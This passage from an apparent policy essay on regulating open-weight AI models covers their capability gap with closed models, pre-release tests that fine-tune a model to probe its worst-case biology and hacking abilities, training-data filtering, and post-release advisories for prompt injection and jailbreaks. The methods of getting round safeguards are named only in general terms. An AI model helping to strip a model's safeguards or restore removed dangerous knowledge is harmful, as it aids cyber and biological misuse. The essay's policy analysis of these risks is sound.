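Open models are also close behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the strongest open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cyber security abilities.

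Safeguards on a hosted model therefore delay misuse for only a limited time. If a closed model becomes able to give serious help with a cyber attack, a model without enforceable safeguards may be able to do the same about half a year later. The Code's exception for protecting weights could also apply to a closed model within months of its release. But the gap gives regulators some warning, because tests of today's closed models indicate what the next open ones may be able to do.

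### Duties before an open release

The main argument for duties before release is that the developer loses most of its control afterwards. A carmaker that misses a flaw can still send a patch, but the publisher of a model may have only one chance to prevent the harm. Tests before release should therefore cover both how the model behaves when released and what others could turn it into.

Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to find out what an attacker might achieve. The altered model still performed worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI had already released. A regulator could require the same test and forbid publication if the altered model exceeded a set danger threshold.

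Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts related to biological threats before training a model. The model resisted attempts to restore that knowledge with 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. But it could still use dangerous information that a user included in a request, and an attacker with more data and computing power might be able to restore the knowledge. A third option is to offer a model only as a hosted service for several months, then publish the weights if no serious problems emerge.

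Opponents of such duties question how much risk each release adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) found that most studies of misuse had not compared open models with what people could already do using closed models or a web search. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, concluded in July 2024 that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks instead. Both judgements concerned much weaker models than today's, but it is still right to measure the risk of a release against what people can already do without it.

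Open weights have benefits that a restriction would take away. Researchers can examine them without the developer's permission, and hospitals can keep patients' data on their own computers. Users also don't have to worry about the developer retiring the model, so a company that has validated a downloaded version can use it for as long as it likes.

The strongest practical objection is that the leading open models come from China. A strict American rule would stop Amazon from publishing a model, but it wouldn't stop Moonshot, the company behind Kimi. The EU's rules apply to foreign developers that supply models in Europe, but they would be hard to enforce once copies of a model are on servers around the world.

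These objections justify a high threshold, but they don't justify having none. Developers could release most open models after basic tests. The altered-model test should be compulsory only for models near the frontier, and the regulator should compare the results with those of models already available. The regulator would also need to add up the effects of several releases, because otherwise each developer could excuse a small increase in danger by pointing to the previous one.

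### What a developer can still do afterwards

Once the weights are public, the developer can still do a good deal about prompt injection, because the model's operators usually want a fix, but very little about jailbreaks, because attackers will keep the vulnerable copy.

The developer can publish an advisory that lists the affected versions and recommends a filter or a restriction on tools, which operators can apply without replacing the model. It can also release patched weights, but each operator has to test them, and anyone who modified the old version has to repeat the modification on the new one.

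Notices to hosts may achieve more. The largest open models need expensive servers, so many people use them through companies that run them as a service. These companies can add a filter or switch to the patched version for all their customers at once. Platforms that distribute weights can attach a warning or stop downloads. Hugging Face stopped downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a notoriously offensive forum, in 2022, but people had already downloaded it more than a thousand times.

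The duty to issue advisories and patches needs a fixed end date because no one can count the copies of a model. The developer could announce the date at release, with a legal minimum of perhaps two years for ordinary models and five for the most capable. Companies that still run the model for others after that date should take over the monitoring because they, unlike the original developer, can see the requests sent to it.
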